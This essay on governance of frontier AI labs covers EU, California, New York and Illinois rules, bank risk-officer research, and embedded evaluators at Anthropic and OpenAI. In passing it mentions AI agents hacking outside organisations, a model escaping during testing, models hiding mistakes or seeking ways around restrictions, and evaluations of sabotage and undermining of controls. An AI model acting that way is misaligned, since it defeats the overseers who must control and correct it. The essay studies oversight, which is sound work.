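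The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical discussions with companies the AI Office's "first tool of choice" and says the formal powers are for cases where those discussions aren't enough. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. More than 30 companies received one, according to Borak (2026), *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Developers of the most advanced models had to answer additional questions about their extra duties. It isn't public whether any of those questions concerned who monitors risk.

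In September a Commission spokesman said AI companies should "get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The next month, Euronews reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents had hacked outside organisations (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers those incidents (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). One question is whether it applies to a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it. The code applies to a model's whole life, including development. If the Act is narrower, the AI Office will have less power over the period before release, when a safety lead's advice is most useful.

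The AI Office may also be understaffed. In 2026, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had wanted 100 people in the safety unit.

### Warnings that California protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to developers that train very large models and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. They must publish and follow a safety framework. The law's full text, reproduced in the legislation tracker GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), lists ten subjects the framework must cover. The ninth is "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes". The law doesn't specify what those practices should be, and it names no officer.

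A lab must keep the promises it puts in its framework. If a lab wrote that its safety lead had to approve every release, and the chief executive then released a model without that approval, the state's attorney general could sue for up to $1 million. This gives the safety lead's approval some legal force, but it also gives the lab's lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague. The lab can also change the framework. It might abolish the approval rule on 1 March, release the model on 2 March, and publish the change with its reasons by the end of the month.

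The whistleblower rules are more useful to a safety lead. They protect "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That is almost exactly a safety lead's job. A lab may not retaliate against such an employee for telling their own boss, the attorney general or a federal authority about a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

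Suppose Ingrid leads safety at a lab in California. On 4 May she tells the chief executive that a new model coached testers through making a nerve agent, and on 18 May he fires her. If she sues, she has to show that her warning probably contributed to his decision. The lab then has to prove, by the much stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have fired her anyway. Meanwhile the court can grant temporary relief, which an appeal by the lab wouldn't suspend. In deciding whether to grant it, the court must consider how her treatment might discourage her colleagues from speaking up. If she wins, the lab may have to pay her legal fees.

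Ingrid's case would be much weaker if the tests had been inconclusive and she had only asked for six more weeks. She might not have had reasonable cause to believe there was a specific and substantial danger, yet much of a safety lead's work is asking for more time when the evidence is unclear. Her case would also be weaker if the chief executive had moved her to another job at the same level and pay, because he could argue that this wasn't retaliation. All three of OpenAI's former heads of preparedness moved to other jobs inside the company.

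SB 53 also gives safety leads a slow way to reach the board. A large developer must let covered employees report dangers anonymously, and must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with any officer or director whom a report accuses. A safety lead could use this process if the chief executive blocked access to the directors. But the directors might not see the report for three months, and if only the safety lead had seen all the test results, readers would soon work out who wrote it.

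### New York's contact and Illinois's auditor

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, doesn't seem to require a risk officer. Like the California and Illinois laws, it requires developers to adopt and publish a safety framework and report critical incidents, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) reports that New York also requires large developers to identify "responsible contacts". A contact is someone for the state to call, and could be a lawyer with no part in judging models.

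New York's AI law also does not protect a safety lead from dismissal. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the New York law has no whistleblower provisions. The state's general employment law may still help a safety lead who reports a danger to the public, but it was not written with AI labs in mind.

Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, copies California's clause on internal governance almost word for word. Large developers must register from January 2027 and have a framework from January 2028. According to Cooley, Illinois also protects whistleblowers and requires internal reporting channels, as California does.

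Illinois differs mainly in requiring an annual independent audit from 1 January 2028. The auditor must assess the company's internal controls in detail, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for putting the rules into practice. This is the closest any of the three states' laws comes to examining a role like the CRO's. An auditor who took the phrase seriously would ask who the safety lead reports to, whether they can reach the board, and what happened the last time they objected to a release. The company would find it hard to hide the answers, because within 30 days of receiving the report it must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state.

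The auditor may not have a financial interest in the company, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the company chooses the auditor, and an auditor who hopes to be rehired next year has some reason to go easy on it. A bad report would mainly give directors, journalists and customers something specific to ask about. It wouldn't by itself oblige the company to change anything about the safety lead's post.

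### One page from OpenAI

OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May. The document is both the company's safety framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the framework that the EU code requires. Its section on responsibility for managing risk fits on one page.

OpenAI OpCo, OpenAI's main operating company, must comply with California's law, and OpenAI Ireland must comply with the EU code. The directors of OpenAI Ireland oversee systemic risk for EU purposes. The page also says that the company manages risks throughout a model's life and carries out legal and compliance reviews, and it refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more detail.

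That covers only oversight, one of the EU code's four jobs. The page doesn't name an executive who owns the risks, a separate executive who monitors them, or anyone who tells the directors whether the system works. Elsewhere in the document, OpenAI mentions a chief compliance officer, who can propose changes to the text and might be a good candidate for the monitoring job. But it doesn't say that the officer has any part in assessing models.

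The choice of the Irish board is also odd. The people who build and test OpenAI's models mostly don't work for the Irish company, and a parent company can normally replace its subsidiary's directors. OpenAI Ireland is the official provider of the models in the EU, so its directors could presumably refuse to offer a model there, but they would have no obvious power to stop a release in the United States. The page doesn't mention the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt releases.

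This doesn't prove that OpenAI has broken the code, because the code lets companies publish only a summary, and the version sent to the AI Office may name an executive for every job. Under SB 53, a short statement about internal governance may well be enough. California's attorney general would find it hard to accuse OpenAI of breaking a promise about its safety lead, because the page contains no such promise.

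OpenAI's rules on who recommends and approves a release are in its Preparedness Framework, but its designated framework under SB 53 is the Frontier Governance Framework, which refers to the older document. If Altman ignored one of those rules, OpenAI could argue that he hadn't breached the framework the law requires it to follow. The attorney general might answer that the reference makes the rules part of that framework. He also has separate leverage over OpenAI, but not its competitors, through the terms of its 2025 restructuring.

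### What happens to a bad arrangement

Suppose a lab makes its head of research its safety lead as well, and its framework accurately says so. California's attorney general could act if the lab left out its governance practices, lied about them or failed to follow them, but SB 53 gives him no power to object that the practices are bad. The law firm Akerman calls this a "buyer beware" approach, which imposes transparency and leaves the public to judge. Akerman also points out that neither California nor New York has a clear way to verify that a developer follows its own framework. From 2028, an Illinois auditor could publicly criticise the lab for combining the two roles, but the lab could keep them combined.

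A bank supervisor, by contrast, can judge the arrangement itself and order the bank to change it. Publication still has some value, because a competitor's better arrangement can embarrass a lab, and employees can quote the published text when management ignores it. But a lab that doesn't mind the criticism can leave its arrangement as it is.

The EU's AI Office might be able to do more. It can require a company to reduce systemic risks, and the code's glossary lists "governance mitigations", including those under Commitment 8, as a way to reduce them. The office could therefore argue that it may order a lab to give risk monitoring to someone who doesn't run research. The lab would reply that the glossary belongs to a voluntary code, and that the Act lets it choose how to control its risks. A lab with $20 billion in worldwide revenue could also be fined up to $600 million in the EU, compared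 with up to $1 million for each violation of California's SB 53.

The AI Office doesn't appear to have tried this argument yet. It would first have to learn that the safety lead lacked independence, and the best source would probably be the safety lead or their staff. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a secure tool that people who work with AI developers can use to report possible violations. The experts who led work on the safety chapter had asked for such a channel in 2025 because they thought existing legal protection for AI whistleblowers was too limited.

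## Would separating safety leads from research make labs safer?

Separating safety leads from research would probably make labs somewhat safer, as long as the leads still saw new models early and reported to directors who were willing to act. The best evidence comes from banks, and it is weaker than a reader of the regulators' rules might expect. Banks with strong risk managers did better in the crisis that began in 2007, but the banks that hired them may have been more careful anyway.

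### Seventy-two banks on their worst days

In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2012; published in the Journal of Finance in 2013), Ellul and Yerramilli scored the risk functions of 72 listed US bank holding companies, which owned 78% of the US banking system's assets at the end of 2007.

Each bank's yearly score combines six facts. Four concern the CRO: whether the bank had one, whether the CRO was an executive officer, whether the CRO was among the five best-paid executives, and how the CRO's pay compared with the CEO's. The other two concern the board committee that oversaw risk: whether any of its independent directors had experience in banking or finance, and whether it met more often than average. The score leaves out who the CRO reported to and who could dismiss the CRO, so it measures the CRO's standing in the bank more than formal independence.

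Ellul and Yerramilli compared these scores with each bank's "tail risk", the average fall in its share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year (about a dozen days). The average fall was 4.7%. Between 1995 and 2010, a bank that scored one standard deviation higher (a fairly typical gap between two banks) had about 5% less tail risk the following year, so its shares would fall by roughly 4.4% on a bad day instead of 4.7%. When they compared each bank only with itself in other years, the reduction was about 13%, which would make the fall 4.1%.

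Banks with high scores in 2005 and 2006 also did better in the crisis. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 10.6% less tail risk in 2007 and 2008, and these banks had fewer bad loans and higher profits. The difference in profits was 89% of the average return on assets. Ellul and Yerramilli urge great caution about the size of the crisis figures, because a simple comparison between banks can't account for unmeasured differences.

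### Did strong CROs cause the difference?

A cautious bank might both make safer loans and hire a powerful CRO. If so, giving a reckless bank an equally powerful CRO might change little.

Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for this worry. The banks whose shares fell furthest during Russia's 1998 financial crisis had weaker risk functions over the following decade, and didn't strengthen them any more than other banks did. These banks seem to have had a preference for risk that persisted after the crisis.

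Comparing each bank with itself over time accounts for a constant taste for risk, but not for a new CEO who sells the riskiest assets and promotes the CRO in the same year. Ellul and Yerramilli therefore looked for something that would strengthen a bank's risk function without affecting its losses in any other way. They used how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk functions between 1998 and 2000. A bank may well follow its peers, and its peers' choices in 1999 shouldn't directly affect its own losses in 2008.

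The results held up. The method isn't conclusive, though, because Congress relaxed the limits on banks' activities in 1999, and banks of similar size may have changed their businesses in similar ways. Ellul and Yerramilli conclude only that changes in risk appetite can't explain the whole pattern. They think both explanations matter in practice.

It is also unclear which part of the score accounts for the results. During the crisis, lower tail risk and fewer bad loans were associated mainly with better oversight by the board's committee, while higher profits were associated with a CRO whose pay was closer to the CEO's. When the economists compared each bank with itself over the longer period, neither part had a statistically significant link to tail risk on its own. A lab that appointed a well-paid safety lead but had no active committee of directors would have little reason to expect the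 same benefit.

### When the CRO reported to the board

*Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) is the study closest to the question about labs. It uses data on 372 US banks, but information on whom the CRO reported to was available for only about 85, mostly the larger ones. It examines share returns from July 2007 to December 2008 and return on equity, which is profit as a share of the owners' capital.

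Banks whose CRO reported directly to the board did significantly better than the others on both measures, and banks whose CRO reported to the CEO did significantly worse. Most other features of risk governance in the study had no significant link with performance. The result supports having safety leads report to directors, but it rests on a small sample and a single crisis. Aebi and colleagues also had no equivalent of the test based on similar-sized banks, so this result, too, may have arisen because careful banks both chose this reporting line and performed better. Sabato worked in risk management at the Royal Bank of Scotland, which gave him a professional interest in the answer.

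The study measured what happened to shareholders, not to depositors or the public. Aebi and colleagues point out that in good years, a bank with a strong CRO may earn less for its shareholders than rivals that take bigger risks. A lab with a strict safety lead could face complaints about lost earnings for much longer. Banks have a crisis every decade or two, which gives cautious ones a chance to show that their caution was justified, whereas a lab might delay five models and never learn whether any of them would have caused a disaster.

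Nobody could yet repeat these studies on AI labs, because there are only a handful of frontier labs and no agreed measure of how risky their models are.

### Studies that point the other way

A CRO who reports to directors depends on what those directors want, and several studies, summarised by Aebi and colleagues, suggest that bank directors often wanted more risk. Erkens and colleagues studied 296 financial firms in 30 countries and found that those with more independent boards had worse share returns in the crisis. Beltratti and Stulz found the same for banks with more shareholder-friendly boards. Boards that pushed for higher profits before 2007 may have got them by encouraging risks that later went wrong.

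Cornett and colleagues found the opposite in about 300 US banks, where those with more independent boards tended to have better results. Part of the disagreement may come from measuring performance by share returns. In the study by Erkens and colleagues, firms with independent boards raised more new capital during the crisis, which hurt existing shareholders but protected creditors. This seems to favour independent directors at AI labs, where the worry is about harm to outsiders.

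The evidence on board expertise is also mixed. Ellul and Yerramilli count financial experience on the risk committee as a strength in their score. But Minton and colleagues found that banks with more financial experts on their boards took more risk before the crisis and did worse during it. This may be because directors who understand a product are more comfortable with it.

In *The Hazards of Expert Control*, Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017) found that large US banks that appointed a CRO later held more of the new, riskier kinds of derivatives. They suggested that trading desks policed themselves less once someone else was officially responsible for risk. A lab's research team could also police itself less if it came to see safety as another department's job.

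Stulz, Tompkins, Williamson and colleagues (2021), in *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*, studied bank risk committees before and after the Dodd-Frank Act required them for banks above a certain size. They found that setting up a risk committee did not reduce a bank's risk on average. They think committees can still be useful, because a good one helps a bank take the right amount of risk, which may not be less than before. Still, the finding is a reason not to expect much from a rule that only requires a committee to exist.

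### The case for separation, premise by premise

The argument for taking safety leads out of research has four premises.

1. The people who build models have more to gain from a release than they personally expect to lose from a rare disaster.

2. A safety lead who works for them will therefore soften some warnings, or see them overruled.

3. A safety lead who works for directors will soften fewer.

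4. The directors will act on the warnings they receive.

The claim about incentives is easier to believe of traders, who may lose nothing when a bet fails, than of AI researchers. Many AI researchers worry about what they are building, and a catastrophe could kill them along with everyone else. But they still have an incentive to take risks, because the danger is uncertain and shared by everyone, while the credit for a successful model goes to the people who built it. This incentive is probably stronger for the head of research, who answers for the launch schedule, than for an engineer.

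The claim that safety leads will soften their warnings fits the results on banks whose CRO reported to the CEO, though it is hard to check at labs. OpenAI acted on the warnings about GPT-6 Astra after the July reorganisation, but the evidence behind them was strong. Pressure from a boss would matter more in a borderline case, such as a test result that a safety lead could honestly describe as either "worrying" or "inconclusive", and outsiders almost never hear about such cases.

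Reporting to directors removes only one source of pressure. The risk manager who wrote anonymously in 2008 had a separate reporting line to the board, but the pressure on him came from colleagues, and no reorganisation would have removed it.

The case for separating safety leads from research assumes that directors will act on what the leads report, and this is its weakest premise. Bank boards often didn't act, and studies of board independence have reached conflicting conclusions about whether outside directors made banks safer. A safety lead might gain more from reporting to OpenAI's directors than to Anthropic's, because OpenAI's are allowed to consider only the mission when they decide on safety, while Anthropic's must also weigh shareholders' interests.

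### The case for integration

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, defended the opposite arrangement in his July memo. According to The Next Web, he wanted safety work to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. A team that first sees a model when it is finished can ask for a delay or better filters, but it can't change how the company trained the model. If the training rewarded the model for hiding its mistakes, the problem would have been easier to fix had the team noticed it several months earlier.

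OpenAI's recent history supports him. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests on a finished model couldn't have caught the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A safety lead who worked outside research and saw only the final version would also have missed it.

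The anonymous risk manager's experience also gives Chen some support, since the manager saw deals too late to build a case against them and blamed separation for his poor relations with the traders.

But Chen's argument is mostly about when safety staff get involved, and much less about who their boss should be. A risk manager can attend the trading desk's morning meeting even if the head of trading doesn't decide their bonus. Chen could reply, with some justification, that people talk more freely to a teammate than to an overseer.

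To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose a lab's models have 100 serious problems over several years. A safety lead inside research sees the work early and notices 80 of them, but she clearly reports only 40 because her boss has a launch to make. A safety lead outside research notices only 50 but clearly reports 45, so separation produces slightly more warnings. If researchers became slightly more guarded and she noticed only 40, she would report 36 at the same rate, and integration would produce more warnings.

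Nobody has measured how many problems safety leads at labs notice or what share they report, so confident claims on either side are premature. In the example, a safety lead who noticed 80 problems and reported nine in ten of them would give 72 clear warnings, which suggests looking for an arrangement that keeps both numbers high.

### A veto without a line role

A lab could try to get both benefits by giving its safety lead full access to research but no responsibility for it. The lead would attend planning meetings, read the results of training runs as they arrive, and have a few analysts who can run their own tests. She would manage no researchers and have no launch targets. She would report to a committee of directors, and could hold a training run or a release for ten days while the committee decides what to do. Some banks give their CRO a comparable power to veto loans but not approve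 them.

In February, Noor reads a plan to reward a model for finishing tasks quickly and tells the team that this could teach it to ignore restrictions. The team changes the plan slightly. In May, tests show the model looking for ways around its restrictions in a small share of runs. The head of research wants to release the model on Thursday, and Noor places a hold on Wednesday. The committee hears both of them the following Monday, and her hold expires if it doesn't decide by the next Saturday.

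The time limit exists to keep one very cautious person from stopping the company indefinitely and to stop the directors from avoiding the decision. It also makes the hold mild enough for Noor to use in a borderline case, where an unlimited veto might feel too drastic.

This wouldn't remove every difficulty. Noor commented on the plan in February and accepted a small change, so in May she has to admit the change wasn't enough. A CRO who votes on a loan has a similar problem, though Noor's is milder because she never approved anything. The researchers might also start holding their real discussions elsewhere. Her right to see training results should therefore be in writing and cover the data itself as well as the meetings.

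Most safety staff could stay where they are. The people who train a model to refuse dangerous requests are doing development work, and Chen is right that they belong close to the other developers. The case for separation is stronger for the much smaller group who judge whether that work succeeded. At OpenAI, Johannes Heidecke's old job combined the two roles, so a lab in that position would have to split one department rather than move all of it.

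None of the bank studies tested a temporary hold. Ellul and Yerramilli didn't record whether a CRO could stop a deal, and Aebi and colleagues recorded whom the CRO reported to but not what powers the CRO had. The argument for a temporary hold therefore rests on reasoning about incentives, and a lab would have to try it to find out whether researchers would keep sharing information with someone who could delay their work.

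### Proposals to copy the banks

People have been suggesting bank-style posts at AI labs for several years. Jonas Schuett, an AI governance researcher, proposed in *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks From AI* (2023) that AI companies divide their risk duties as banks do. He argued that this could reveal risks nobody was covering and help directors oversee managers. The same year, he argued separately for internal audit teams at labs.

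Schuett also led *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance*, a 2023 survey that asked 51 experts from labs, universities and civil society about 50 practices labs might adopt, including appointing a CRO, setting up a board risk committee and creating an internal audit team. On average, they agreed with all 50. That is encouraging, but agreeing in a survey doesn't commit anyone to act, and an expert could support the whole list without saying which items a lab should fund first or whom the CRO should be able to overrule.

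The EU's 2025 code of practice went further by describing a separate executive to monitor risk, though a lab can sign the code and still justify a different arrangement. In 2026 the labs' promises have mainly been about working with outsiders. Anthropic, for example, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one version, in which evaluators inside a lab would try to confirm or disprove the company's specific safety claims and report the results publicly. Apollo Research drew many of its principles from auditing in other high-stakes industries. It also warned that the evaluations might accomplish little if their findings didn't have much influence on the company's decisions.

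The evaluator's job under these proposals would be closer to a bank auditor's than to a CRO's. An evaluator can check the statement "our monitors catch most attempts at sabotage", but someone else still has to decide whether "most" is good enough to release the model, and the proposals would not change that person's role.

### METR's staff inside Anthropic

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, a blog post by Gyges (2026), quotes Dario Amodei's September 2026 promise to give outside evaluators such as METR ongoing, employee-like access. The evaluators would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess models during and after training. Amodei cited a precedent in banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside a bank alongside its employees.

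The access began the following month, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes reports in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that the six received company equipment, a place to work and access to internal tools. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate.

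METR published its first high-access report on 5 November, about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

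This is reasonable to keep secret, since publishing it might speed up the race that worries METR, but readers then have to trust METR on much that they can't check. METR did secure an important right to disclose that Anthropic made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material, so Anthropic can't quietly delete the basis for a conclusion.

Gyges, writing before the access began, thinks METR can't be a meaningful check because it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. He also quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties to a client might have to withdraw from the audit.

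The objection about authority is right, and Anthropic's comparison with banking makes it easy to miss. The objection about social ties is weaker than it sounds, because few people can assess a frontier model and many of them know each other. Bank examiners also get to know the bankers they work beside. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) says the November report made people in the field worry about how close the leading companies were to using AI to build more powerful models without human help. METR can evidently publish conclusions that alarm people. It is still unknown how Anthropic would respond to a report that it had broken its own policy.

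### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman also promised employee-like access in September. The agreements OpenAI announced on 16 November are narrower. Besides METR, they cover Apollo Research, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models.

METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for success. It can set its own priorities within the agreed access. Apollo Research will have six people inside the company for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will investigate whether models try to undermine the controls placed on them. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, though he is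 glad OpenAI is getting the help.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest public terms for an embedded assessment. Transluce staff, whom OpenAI must approve, will spend six weeks from early December reviewing the company's tests for deception and similar behaviour. They can see a handful of models and selected records, and OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more. Transluce accepts no payment and says its staff will not have employee-level access.

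The most valuable term gives Transluce access to OpenAI's directors. Transluce will report its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which can halt a release. Transluce can also take disputes to the SSC if OpenAI's managers don't resolve them. The outside group, on a six-week visit, therefore has a clearer written right to reach the directors than Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety.

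The public will learn less, because OpenAI can ask for redactions and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap, because a safety lead most needs outside support before a release, when the model is still internal. OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This delay makes sense for a security hole that attackers could use, but less sense for a finding that the company released a model too early.

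Assessors' access to staff is another weak point. NPR reports that if an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo Research's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of evaluation, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list.

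According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo Research also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the team establishes it independently. If Jain told the team that an executive had overruled her, OpenAI could decline to confirm it. Apollo Research could then say that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and explain how this limited its conclusions, so readers would at least know that something was missing.

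### How this compares with a bank examiner

The evaluators at both companies have less power than a resident bank examiner, but more freedom to tell the public what they found.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Resident bank examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for access | Anthropic's promise | A six-week agreement | Law |
| What they can see | Internal tools, with employee-like access | Selected models, tests and records | The bank's books, records and staff |
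| What they can publish | Their conclusions, after redactions | Findings on released models, after redactions | Very little, because most findings are confidential |
| What they can order | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing alone, but their agency can order changes and impose fines |
| Who chooses them | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI chose Transluce and approves its staff | The supervisor |

Being able to publish findings is an advantage. Silicon Valley Bank's depositors learned about the bank's unresolved supervisory findings only after it had failed. If METR had a similar list of unresolved problems at a lab, it could publish at least its main conclusions while there was still time to act.

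But a lab can ignore a critical report and decline to renew the arrangement that produced it, whereas a bank can't dismiss its examiners. A CRO can therefore warn the CEO that examiners will ask about a decision next month, and that the agency may then force the bank to reverse it. A safety lead at Anthropic can warn only that METR will ask about it and perhaps publish. That is a weaker threat, though it should still make an executive more careful, especially now that the company has public shareholders.

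Outside evaluators cannot do the safety lead's daily work. They examine a few claims in depth over weeks or months, but someone has to judge every new model, often within days. They would be most useful to a safety lead whose boss doubts the evidence, because they could repeat the test and take the result to the directors. Someone would still have to act on that result. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had far more power than evaluators such as METR or Transluce, yet the bank went months without a chief risk officer.
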